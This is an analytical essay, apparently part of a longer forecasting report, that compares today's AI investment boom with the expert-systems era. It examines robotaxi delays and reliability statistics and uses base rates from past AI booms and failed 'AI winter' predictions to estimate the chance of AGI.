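Income from outside AI may also be nearing the limit of what it can fund. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and that SpaceX had arranged a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. AI shares had fallen around the world as investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off quickly. A company that can no longer pay for its data centres from advertising depends on investors again, much as the start-ups of the 1980s did.

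### Revenue divided by investment

Dividing revenue by investment gives a rough comparison of the two booms. For 1985, the revenue is estimated sales of AI products, and the investment is Senator's figure. For 2026, the revenue is that of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investment is the capital spending of the four large companies. Anthropic should finish the year with about $54 billion in revenue if the last quarter continues at October's rate, and OpenAI expects $35 billion.

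| Year | AI revenue | AI investment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about $0.2 billion | about $1 billion | 0.2 |
| 2025 | $17.7 billion | $410 billion | 0.04 |
| 2026 | about $90 billion | about $725 billion | 0.12 |

On this measure the expert-systems boom looks healthier than the present one, but neither ratio is precise. The figure for 1985 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The later figures leave out what the four companies earn from AI and include their capital spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Much of the investment in 1985 was probably wages, which pay for one year's work, while a data centre lasts several years. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts five years, one year's share of its cost is $145 billion, and the ratio rises to about 0.6.

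The level of the ratio therefore cannot distinguish deep learning from expert systems. The change between 2025 and 2026 is better evidence, because the figures for both years were calculated with the same method. Revenue grew fivefold while investment grew by 77%, so the ratio tripled. If that continues, customers could soon be paying for a large part of the boom. But today's ratio will look much like that of 1985 if revenue growth slows while the spending commitments remain.

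### Suppliers that finance their customers

Critics argue that some of the industry's revenue is circular. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money on its chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and the developer has new computers, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

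Arrangements like this exist on a large scale. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or run data centres, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11%, and Anthropic has in turn committed $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. The amounts in PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026) add up to about $1.25 trillion in obligations from OpenAI to seven suppliers by April, though such totals probably mix firm contracts with plans.

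This objection is stronger against the suppliers' revenue than against the developers'. The $26 billion appears in Anthropic's accounts as money raised, so it does not inflate the $16.96 billion that customers paid in the third quarter. It also covers only 3% of Anthropic's commitments. Most of the about $105 billion that Anthropic raised in November came from other investors, since Anthropic (2026) announced it was selling about 956 million shares to the public at $83 each.

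Circular financing makes a collapse more likely to spread. In the 1980s, a failing vendor of expert-system shells did little harm to IBM. Today, if Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue fell sharply, its suppliers would lose sales while their shares in the company lost value. The suppliers would then have less money to invest in AI when the developers most needed it.

### Pilots without profit

Customers can also pay for a technology that doesn't benefit them. The MIT finding that 95% of generative AI pilots were failing suggests that many companies are still experimenting, as they were in 1985. If so, they may stop paying when they set their next budgets.

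Anthropic's figures suggest that at least some customers have moved past that stage. Its net revenue retention is about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend nine times as much in total, even after counting those who left. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950. Pilots can fail at most companies while a few uses grow quickly. Programming is the most likely example, since Anthropic has won much of the corporate market with its coding tools.

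Higher spending does not prove that customers are making a profit. In the 1980s, companies enlarged their AI groups for several years before closing them. Anthropic also gets about a quarter of its revenue from its five largest customers, and it warns that large customers could reduce their spending or leave, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A few years of steady renewals would be much stronger evidence than one year of rapid growth.

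### What revenue can tell a forecaster

Relational databases earned Oracle a fortune, but nobody treats their success as a step towards AGI. The internet made even larger fortunes, and it eventually helped AI by supplying the photographs for ImageNet and the text for language models. Google's advertising also paid for a good deal of research. But an observer in 1999 could not have predicted from online sales that neural networks would start to succeed in 2012.

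AI revenue is more relevant to judging progress toward AGI than database revenue is, because an AGI could do almost any job and would presumably earn a great deal. Growing sales across many unrelated kinds of work would be some evidence of such progress. Sales concentrated in programming are weaker evidence, just as DEC's savings from XCON showed little beyond the system's ability to configure computers.

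Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI systems develop their successors, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors who accept that plan may be betting on something close to AGI. But most customers are buying help with today's work, so their payments are not evidence about whether the plan will succeed.

Revenue matters to Davidson's formula mainly because it affects how long research continues at its present level. Suppose a forecaster restarts the count in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/50. If the money ran out in 2031 and serious work then stopped, the 20-year forecast from 2026 would fall from 24% to 7%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it would fall from 6% to 1.6%. Strong sales are a good reason to expect research to continue for the full 20 years, but they don't help much in choosing between 1/50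 and 1/300.

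## Self-driving cars: a stall within deep learning

Self-driving cars had funding, confident engineers and impressive demonstrations years before they had many paying passengers. Companies also promised results by specific dates, most of which have passed. Driving is therefore a good test of whether a field can look like a new regime within deep learning and still disappoint.

In the 1980s, engineers had to write rules for DARPA's vehicle to recognise a road. After AlexNet, they could instead train networks on labelled pictures to find lanes, pedestrians and traffic lights. A typical self-driving system uses such networks to identify what is around the car, predicts how everything will move, and chooses a path. In October 2015 Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo the next year, sent a blind man named Steve Mahan through Austin, Texas, alone in a car with no steering wheel or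 pedals.

### Promises from 2015 to 2019

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Most of the promises in the table were about robotaxi services.

| Date | Company | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Google | Project head Chris Urmson aims to make sure his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence |
| December 2015 | Tesla | Elon Musk expects "complete autonomy in approximately two years" |
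| August 2016 | Ford | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" vehicle in a ride service in 2021 |
| September 2016 | Lyft | Self-driving fleets will provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" |
| November 2017 | General Motors (GM) | Robotaxis in large numbers in dense cities in 2019 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 new cars in two years of production from 2020, enough for a million trips a day |
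| April 2019 | Tesla | Musk is "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" |

Some of this was salesmanship. Tesla was already charging customers for an unfinished "Full Self-Driving" package, and every company on the list needed to attract engineers or investors. But the carmakers also risked their own money. Ford committed $1 billion to the start-up Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen followed in 2019 with cash and a business that it valued at $2.6 billion in total. GM bought another start-up, Cruise, in 2016 and eventually spent more than $10 billion on it.

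The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of deals in self-driving cars between August 2014 and June 2017, though the total included takeovers of established suppliers. In October 2022 *Bloomberg Businessweek* put total spending at around $100 billion and said the cars were not making progress.

### Argo AI and Cruise

The retreat began after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. Uber handed its self-driving unit to another company in 2020, and Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021.

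Argo closed in October 2022, five months after it started running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off", and Ford shifted to systems that assist a human driver.

Cruise got further. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and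 the time and money needed to expand.

Neither company had enough sales to survive without its sponsors. Waymo didn't either, but its owner, Alphabet, could keep funding it from advertising income. The difference in sponsors therefore explains some of the closures, but not why Waymo was also years late.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

A demonstration shows how a car performs on ordinary trips, whereas a taxi service without drivers needs serious failures to be extremely rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how much driving it would take to show that they are. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. If a car has a chance F of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of covering n miles without one is:

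**(1 − F)ⁿ**

A fleet as deadly as human drivers could cover a short distance without a death by luck. To be 95% confident that a clean record is not luck of this kind, the distance must be long enough that such a fleet would have only a 5% chance of managing it. Setting the expression above to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

**n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles**

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than people would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years with the same 100 cars, and the test would still have a 50% chance of failing to detect the difference.

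By 2015 Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of doing the same, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of a low death rate. Injuries are more common, so their rate can be measured over fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars' injury rate was lower.

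This calculation is about proving safety, and a car can be safe before anyone has proved it. The reports that companies had to file in California on how often test drivers took over are better evidence that the cars were not ready. Waymo's drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 11,000 miles in 2018, so the distance between takeovers roughly doubled each year. Human drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. At one doubling a year, Waymo would have needed between five and six more years to reach that figure, which it would have done around 2024.

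That estimate is crude because many takeovers prevented nothing worse than an awkward manoeuvre, the improvement was uneven, and each company decided which takeovers to report. But the reports were public, and anyone who extended the trend in 2018 would have made a much more accurate forecast than the companies did.

### Rare situations

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation that a car can't handle, and each comes up once in 10 million miles. Together they cause a failure every 10,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers fix each kind as soon as a car in the fleet encounters it.

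| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds of situation left | Miles between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 905 | 11,000 |
| 10 million | 368 | 27,000 |
| 50 million | 7 | 1.5 million |

The first million miles achieve very little, because nine out of ten of the situations a car must handle have not come up yet. Large fleets encounter them much faster, but a company can't responsibly run a large fleet without drivers until its cars can handle most of them.

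The example is too optimistic because it assumes that every repair works the first time. Waymo's experience with roadworks shows that some don't. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen such cases. Waymo resumed the service in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November.

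Nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents, but CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also lists cars that passed stopped school buses, drove into flooded streets and shut down during a power cut. Most human drivers cope with all of these situations without special training.

### Maps, remote assistance and regulation

Waymo simplifies the problem by mapping each city in detail before offering rides there. The car can then compare what its sensors detect with where the kerbs, lanes and traffic lights should be. This improves reliability, but each new city takes work to map, and roadworks make the map wrong in the places where it would be most useful.

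Remote assistance covers some of the situations the software still can't handle. In an ambiguous situation, a Waymo car can send its camera images to a person, who answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. The labor cost depends on how often cars need help. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car and that the workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time.

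Remote staff can help only a limited number of cars at once, so cars may have to wait when many need help at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars could generally treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but many sent requests for a person to confirm. The backlog left cars waiting in the road.

Regulation has slowed some services. Tesla still has a safety driver in every robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026) attributes this to California's rules, while Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) attributes it to Tesla's unwillingness to share its data with the state.

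Regulation can't have been the main cause of the delay. If it had been, robotaxis should have spread quickly in Arizona and Texas while permits held them up in California. Arizona explicitly allowed cars without drivers from March 2018, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public there until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix suburbs.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

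The table shows the scale of four operators. The figures for Waymo come from Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), those for Tesla from UA.News, and those for the two Chinese companies from their third-quarter results, Baidu's (2026) and Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

| Operator | Scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Over 4,000 cars, 15 American markets, over 500,000 paid rides a week | No public freeway rides since November |
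| Tesla | Nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September | Parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly on slower roads |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, in up to 30 cities | Some cities, such as London, only at the testing stage |
| Pony AI | 2,768 robotaxis, with 3,500 planned by the end of the year | Operating loss of $68.7 million in the quarter |

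Waymo says its weekly rides have grown tenfold from about 50,000 in May 2024, and a regulator's figures support the claim. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so the cost of a ride includes a lot of empty driving.

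Waymo's own safety figures, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Kalra and Paddock's national figure for human drivers is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, only slightly above Waymo's 0.67. But city streets have far more crashes per mile than freeways and country roads, and people don't report every minor injury, so Waymo's benchmark is probably the better comparison. Insurers, who lose money if they misjudge risk, provide some support. Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million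 miles than expected from human drivers. Pony AI's insurance premiums have fallen to about 40% of those for a taxi with a driver.

At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet will have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026. It has not met their standard, because that distance assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo car was not at fault, but the death rate for human drivers includes every death, regardless of fault. With this death counted, Waymo would need at least 435 million miles to meet the standard.

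Tesla has a much smaller record, and its two million miles are too few to show that its cars match people even on injuries. In July 2025 Musk promised that owners in some areas would be able to use their cars without supervision by the end of the year. Tesla now expects this to begin in the second quarter of 2027, only for cars that join its robotaxi network and only within the zones where the network already operates. But the network itself is expanding. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, began carrying passengers in a second city on 19 November.

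The Chinese services are large but harder to judge. Baidu reports an "outstanding safety record" without giving crash rates, and its autonomous kilometres may include some with a safety driver. Pony AI's robotaxi revenue rose 165% in a year to $17.8 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). The company's total revenue still covers only about 39% of its costs.

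### Failed boom, delay or narrow success?

Self-driving cars now provide half a million paid rides a week, which is a real business, and the cars on city streets seem to be safer than human drivers. Expert systems never recovered in this way. Investors in Argo and Cruise could reasonably call self-driving a failed boom, and in 2022 that was also a plausible description of the technology, but it is wrong now.

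The case for a simple delay is stronger. Mahan rode through Austin alone in 2015, and Waymo opened its service to the public there in March 2025, so the delay in that city was almost ten years. But the service is much smaller than companies had promised. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week are about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day it had described in 2018. Its cars drive about 200 million miles a year, roughly one in every 15,000 of the about 3 trillion miles Americans drive.

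Self-driving cars are therefore best described as a narrow success that arrived late and needed a lot of engineering besides deep learning. Neural networks made the cars possible, but Waymo's service also depends on city maps, expensive sensors, remote staff and years of fixing particular faults. Tesla has tried to rely more on learning, using cameras and no detailed city maps, in the hope that its cars would work everywhere. So far they have covered less than 1% of Waymo's driverless distance, and Tesla has had to restrict them to small zones.

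That judgement could change if companies start operating in new cities with little local preparation, because the long wait would then look more like an ordinary delay. Pony AI trains its software by trial and error in simulated traffic to handle rare situations, and says this lets it enter new cities faster.

Most of the six tests would have raised doubts about self-driving in 2018. Money and staff were growing fast, and the people in charge expected success within a few years. But customers paid for almost none of the work, and nobody had a formula for how many more miles or how much computing would make a car reliable. The breadth test does not apply to a single field. On the pace test, the takeover reports showed real improvement, but the cars had started far below the reliability a driverless service needed.

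### Reliability and AGI forecasts

To match a person at a task, a system must not fail at it too often. A system that completes a month's work in a demonstration but ruins one project in five would not qualify as AGI. METR's time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

If a model's failure rate halves every year, going from 50% success to 90% takes a little over two years, and going from 90% to 99.99% takes another ten. The rate of progress is the same throughout, but someone who watched only demonstrations would think the system was nearly finished after the first two years.

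The lag between a convincing demonstration and reliable performance can make a large difference to a forecast. A restart in 2012 with a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 24% chance of AGI in the 20 years after 2026. If the 1/50 instead applies to a convincing demonstration, and reliable performance takes ten more years, AGI would arrive within those 20 years only if the demonstration came in the first ten, which lowers the chance to 14%. Ten years is how long driving took in one city, so it illustrates the effect and is not an estimate for AGI.

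The lag will probably be shorter in office work. A car has to react within a second, and its mistakes can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who uses a model to write a program can test the result and discard it if it doesn't work, so a model that fails one time in ten can still be useful. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a model on test tasks at once, whereas a test car has to drive each mile on the road in real time. Most office software also doesn't need a permit, as robotaxis do in California.

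These advantages are smaller where nobody checks the work before it takes effect. An agent that can move money or change a company's computer systems can do serious damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Medicine and law also have rules about who may do the work. Driving, moreover, is a single task with clear rules, and a crash is easy to recognise. Much of what AGI would have to do has no such clear sign of failure, so engineers may take longer to find the faults.

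## How much past false starts should lower confidence now

Self-driving cars disappointed people during the deep-learning boom. Some sceptics also distrust the whole boom because of how earlier ones ended. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten asked believers in AGI to compare their forecasts carefully with the many that had failed, and to explain why the same blind spots could not recur.

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

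1. Earlier booms looked about as promising as this one.
2. None of them led to AGI.
3. The present boom is another of the same kind.
4. So a forecaster who restarts the count now deserves little trust.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has defended most of this argument for years, partly from experience. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls that as a graduate student in Chicago he read about Doug Lenat's work and believed the press's "gushy" forecasts. He left for Silicon Valley in 1984 to join the boom.

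### Did the earlier booms look as promising?

Hanson argues in *This Time Isn't Different* that most earlier booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, which people often cite as reasons this boom is different. He adds in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that people in each boom have pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations.

Muehlhauser quotes Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found the field in "explosive growth". "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that," Hillis said, and by the time he joined the laboratory a few years later, researchers were struggling to apply their methods to larger problems.

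But the earlier booms did poorly on the six tests, which require more than demonstrations. All five booms passed the test for growth of inputs, and none passed the tests for breadth, pace or returns to inputs. Computers had become cheaper before each boom, but nobody could show that more computing would bring predictable gains in many subjects at once.

A sceptic can fairly object that these verdicts were made in hindsight. Symbolic AI, expert systems and the neural networks of 1988 were all close calls on breadth, and a more generous judge might have passed all three.

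### How many AGI forecasts failed?

Earlier AI booms did not lead to AGI, but they produced fewer failed forecasts of AGI than the number of booms suggests. Muehlhauser examined the claim that people have repeatedly overhyped AI and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts discussed AGI as a medium-term possibility. By one account he cites, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Most companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s were not trying to build such a machine. The record therefore contains one clear case, not five, of leading researchers wrongly expecting AGI soon.

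Some early forecasters left plenty of room for error. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work together for a period before machines could do much of the thinking alone. He suggested this period might last 15 years, but said it could be "10 or 500".

Hanson describes bursts of excitement about automation in the 1820s, 1910s, 1930s, 1960s and 1980s. He says that if people have made the same kind of forecast five times and been wrong each time, the chance that they are right this time is perhaps "no more than one in five". He adds that a one-in-five chance could still be worth taking seriously.

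Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/7 chance of success after five failures, so 1/5 is slightly high. But three of Hanson's five bursts came before electronic computers, so they provide little evidence about AGI. If we count only the bursts of the 1960s and 1980s, the rule gives 1/4.

A method can also fail in one boom and still be the right method. In 1986 Hanson wrote a parable about AI research in which a king pays experts to look for gold. They buy bulldozers, search where it is easy to drive, and build demonstration hills filled with polished gold bars. After years of little success, the king stops paying. Hanson adds in a postscript that there really was gold in the hills. The parable fits the neural networks of 1986, since AlexNet succeeded 26 years later.

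### Is the present boom the same kind?

Hanson thinks past false starts should lower confidence now, mainly because innovation usually comes in small steps. He argues that most useful tools are specialised and that intelligence probably depends on a great many of them, so no single method should bring AGI suddenly closer. In *This AI boom will also bust*, he compares two innovations in pipes. One that makes every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth a great deal, while one that improves only the very largest pipes may be worth much less. He expected deep learning to be more like the second.

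He also studied about 900 kinds of American jobs from 1999 to 2019 and found that automation had not accelerated and that the job features that predicted it had not changed. Technology shares had also risen less dramatically over the previous decade than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

This is reasonable evidence about deep learning up to 2019, but it ends before companies sold language models on a large scale. A single model now helps with programming, translation and law, so it is more like an improvement to every size of pipe. Hanson told AI Impacts that large innovations with a big effect on a system's performance could change his mind. He also conceded that past experience would not be relevant if the regime changed. A sceptic therefore can't use the earlier failures alone to show that the regime is the same, because those failures are relevant only if it is.

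Hanson said that the most direct evidence of a coming transformation would be customers paying for the new systems. He bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that the GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language* (2020), a forecasting question on the bet, resolved against him. The loss undermines his claim that this boom looked like the others, though it does not show that AGI is near.

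Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, relies less on history. He doubts that current techniques can produce general intelligence, however well they do on narrow tasks. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet against AGI with the tests fixed in advance, and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched his stake. The tests included answering questions about the characters in a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

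These tests improve on an argument from past booms because their results don't depend on what happened in 1984. But they test for AGI itself, so a system could still fail at cooking long after a new regime had raised the yearly chance of AGI.

Senator is less sceptical than his comparison with expert systems might suggest. He considers it "not inconceivable" that language models will transform the world and does not rule out reaching AGI by scaling up current techniques.

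EconoFact notes that investment and share prices collapsed for both railways and the internet, although both technologies proved valuable. Canals, however, were replaced by railways, and EconoFact suggests that something similar could happen to language models. A financial crash would therefore not settle whether deep learning was a false start, because investors can lose money on a method that works.

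Supporters of the present boom have made some weak arguments too. *AI Winter Sets In* reported little sign of a coming winter, partly because technical leaders knew the shortcomings of deep learning and were working on them. The speakers on the 1984 panel also knew the shortcomings of expert systems and were working on them, but that did not prevent their decline. The article's other reason, that AI was earning significant revenue, has become much stronger since.

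### Estimating a false-alarm rate

A test is useful for forecasting only if real regimes pass it more often than false starts do. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that a false start passes. Suppose k of the five false starts passed. Laplace's rule then puts the rate at:

**(k + 1) / 7**

When a new method passes the test, the odds that it has begun a real regime increase by this factor:

**chance that a real regime passes / chance that a false start passes**

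The numerator cannot exceed 1, so the factor is at most 7/(k + 1), where k is the number of false starts that passed the test. Another method's success on the test would multiply the odds by at most 1.4 if four false starts had passed it, and by at most 7 if none had.

| Test | False starts that passed | False-alarm rate | Largest increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0 of 5 | 1/7 | 7 times |
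| Pace | 0 of 5 | 1/7 | 7 times |
| Returns to inputs | 0 of 5 | 1/7 | 7 times |
| Growth of inputs | 5 of 5 | 6/7 | 1.2 times |
| Paying use | 1 of 5 | 2/7 | 3.5 times |
| Expert expectation | 1 of 5 | 2/7 | 3.5 times |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a nearly 5,000-fold increase, which is absurd. The tests are not independent, since a method that overtakes others in many fields will usually also improve quickly and attract customers. A cautious forecaster might treat breadth, pace and returns to inputs as one piece of evidence and allow a sevenfold increase in total.

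Before looking at the tests, the forecaster could start with the 1/7 probability that Laplace's rule gives after five false starts, or odds of 1 to 6. If the odds increase sevenfold, they become 7 to 6, a 54% chance that deep learning has begun a new regime. Starting from Hanson's one in five, the same increase in the odds gives 64%.

To turn this into a forecast, we use a yearly chance of AGI that starts at 1/50 in 2012 if the new regime is real, and the original count, which starts at 1/300, if it is not. If 2026 ends without AGI, this gives a 15% chance of AGI in the next 20 years. A forecaster who ignored the tests and kept the probability of a new regime at 1/7 would say 8%, and one who was certain of the new regime would say 24%.

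There are several reasons to distrust the sevenfold figure.

The cases are few and overlap. Expert systems and the Fifth Generation shared methods, advocates and a decade. If the five booms amount to only two independent cases, the largest increase in the odds falls from sevenfold to fourfold, but the starting chance rises from 1/7 to 1/4, so the final figure is 57% instead of 54%. With n false starts and none passing, the starting odds are 1 to n + 1 and the largest increase is a factor of n + 2. Multiplying them gives final odds of n + 2 to n + 1, which are always slightly better than even, so adding more failed booms of this kind would barely change the answer.

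The tests came afterwards, and a different judge might have reached different verdicts. If symbolic AI, expert systems and the neural networks of 1988 had all passed the breadth test, the largest increase that test could support would fall from a factor of seven to 1.75.

Nobody has built AGI, so no regime has been confirmed as real, and nobody can estimate how often a real one would pass a test. If real regimes pass only half the time at this stage, passing multiplies the odds by 3.5 instead of seven, and the 54% becomes 37%. Deep learning failed three tests in 2016, so if it has begun a real regime, real regimes can fail tests early on.

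The calculation therefore gives a rough upper limit for a cautious forecaster, and 54% is already well short of certainty.

### Scoring a restart in 1982

We can also check how much past restarts would have reduced a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose two forecasters started counting in 1956 with the same first-trial probability, and one of them restarted the count at the end of 1982. AGI had not arrived by the end of 2012, so whichever forecaster gave that outcome the higher probability did better.

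With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecaster who never restarted gave 56 years without AGI a probability of 99/155, or 64%. The forecaster who restarted once gave 99/125 to the 26 years before the restart and 99/129 to the 30 years after it, which multiply to 61% for the full 56 years. The last column of the table adds a forecaster who restarted in 1958, 1982 and 1986.

| First-trial probability | Never restarted | Restarted in 1982 | Restarted three times |
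|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| 1/100 | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| 1/50 | 47% | 41% | 39% |
| 1/10 | 14% | 6% | 4% |

Restarting, even at every boom, hardly affected the scores of cautious forecasters. For forecasters who began at 1/10, a single restart cut the score by more than half, but they had already done badly without restarting.

Restarting the count made forecasts worse when it was combined with a higher yearly chance. A forecaster who restarted in 1982 and raised the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/50 would have given a 57% probability to what happened, compared with 84% for one who kept the original count. The record therefore supports much more caution about raising the yearly chance than about excluding old failures.

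This way of scoring favours sceptics, because AGI did not arrive during the period. Someone who declared AGI impossible would have scored perfectly, but could never have recognised a real new regime. If AGI had arrived in 1995, the forecaster who restarted in 1982 would have scored better than the one who did not.

### The winters that did not come

Sceptics have also made failed forecasts. In *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski thought a winter would come "perhaps sooner rather than later". The post had nearly 250,000 views within six months, according to his *AI winter* update.

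His main technical argument was that deep learning did not scale. Image-recognition networks had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times as much computing as AlexNet. He argued that more computing was of little use without far more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He also cited the poor record of self-driving cars and the fact that Andrew Ng, a leading promoter of deep learning, was tweeting less.

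Piekniewski was largely right about self-driving cars, but he was wrong to treat image recognition as a guide to deep learning as a whole. Networks had little room left to improve on the standard image benchmark because they had nearly solved it, while the internet held an enormous supply of text for language models. Other forecasters also gave driving too much weight. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) tied the fear of a winter to carmakers' missed promises and the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car.

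At the start of 2020, the BBC article *Researchers* asked whether an AI winter was near. Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI, described a "general feeling of plateau", and Marcus said that current techniques could "only carry us so far". The roboticist Noel Sharkey preferred the term "AI autumn". Others disagreed, including DeepMind, which thought researchers had only begun to explore what was possible. Kaplan's group published its scaling laws for language models the same year.

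Some doubters were less confident. Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter?* (2019) gave a 10% chance that AI would clearly decline over roughly the next five years, a 40% chance that it clearly would not, and a 50% chance of an ambiguous result. The post noted that computing used for AI could not keep growing at its recent rate, but still predicted that researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019. This was a sensible way to take the earlier busts into account without assuming that another was due.

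It was reasonable to fear an AI winter in 2018. AlexNet was six years old, and the expert-systems boom had lasted about seven years. But people who doubted deep learning could lose out. Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten left a doctoral programme in AI in 2016, thinking deep learning was a fad.

People have kept betting on a collapse since then. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed on odds that imply a one-in-six chance of a crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is not Gary Marcus.) A crash requires at least two of three things:

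- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 falls below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for either year falls below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic passed their thresholds many times over in both years, so Remmelt, who bet on a crash, can no longer win.

Another AI winter could still come. The deep learning boom has lasted 14 years, twice as long as the expert systems boom, but the first boom in symbolic AI lasted 18 years by the usual dates.
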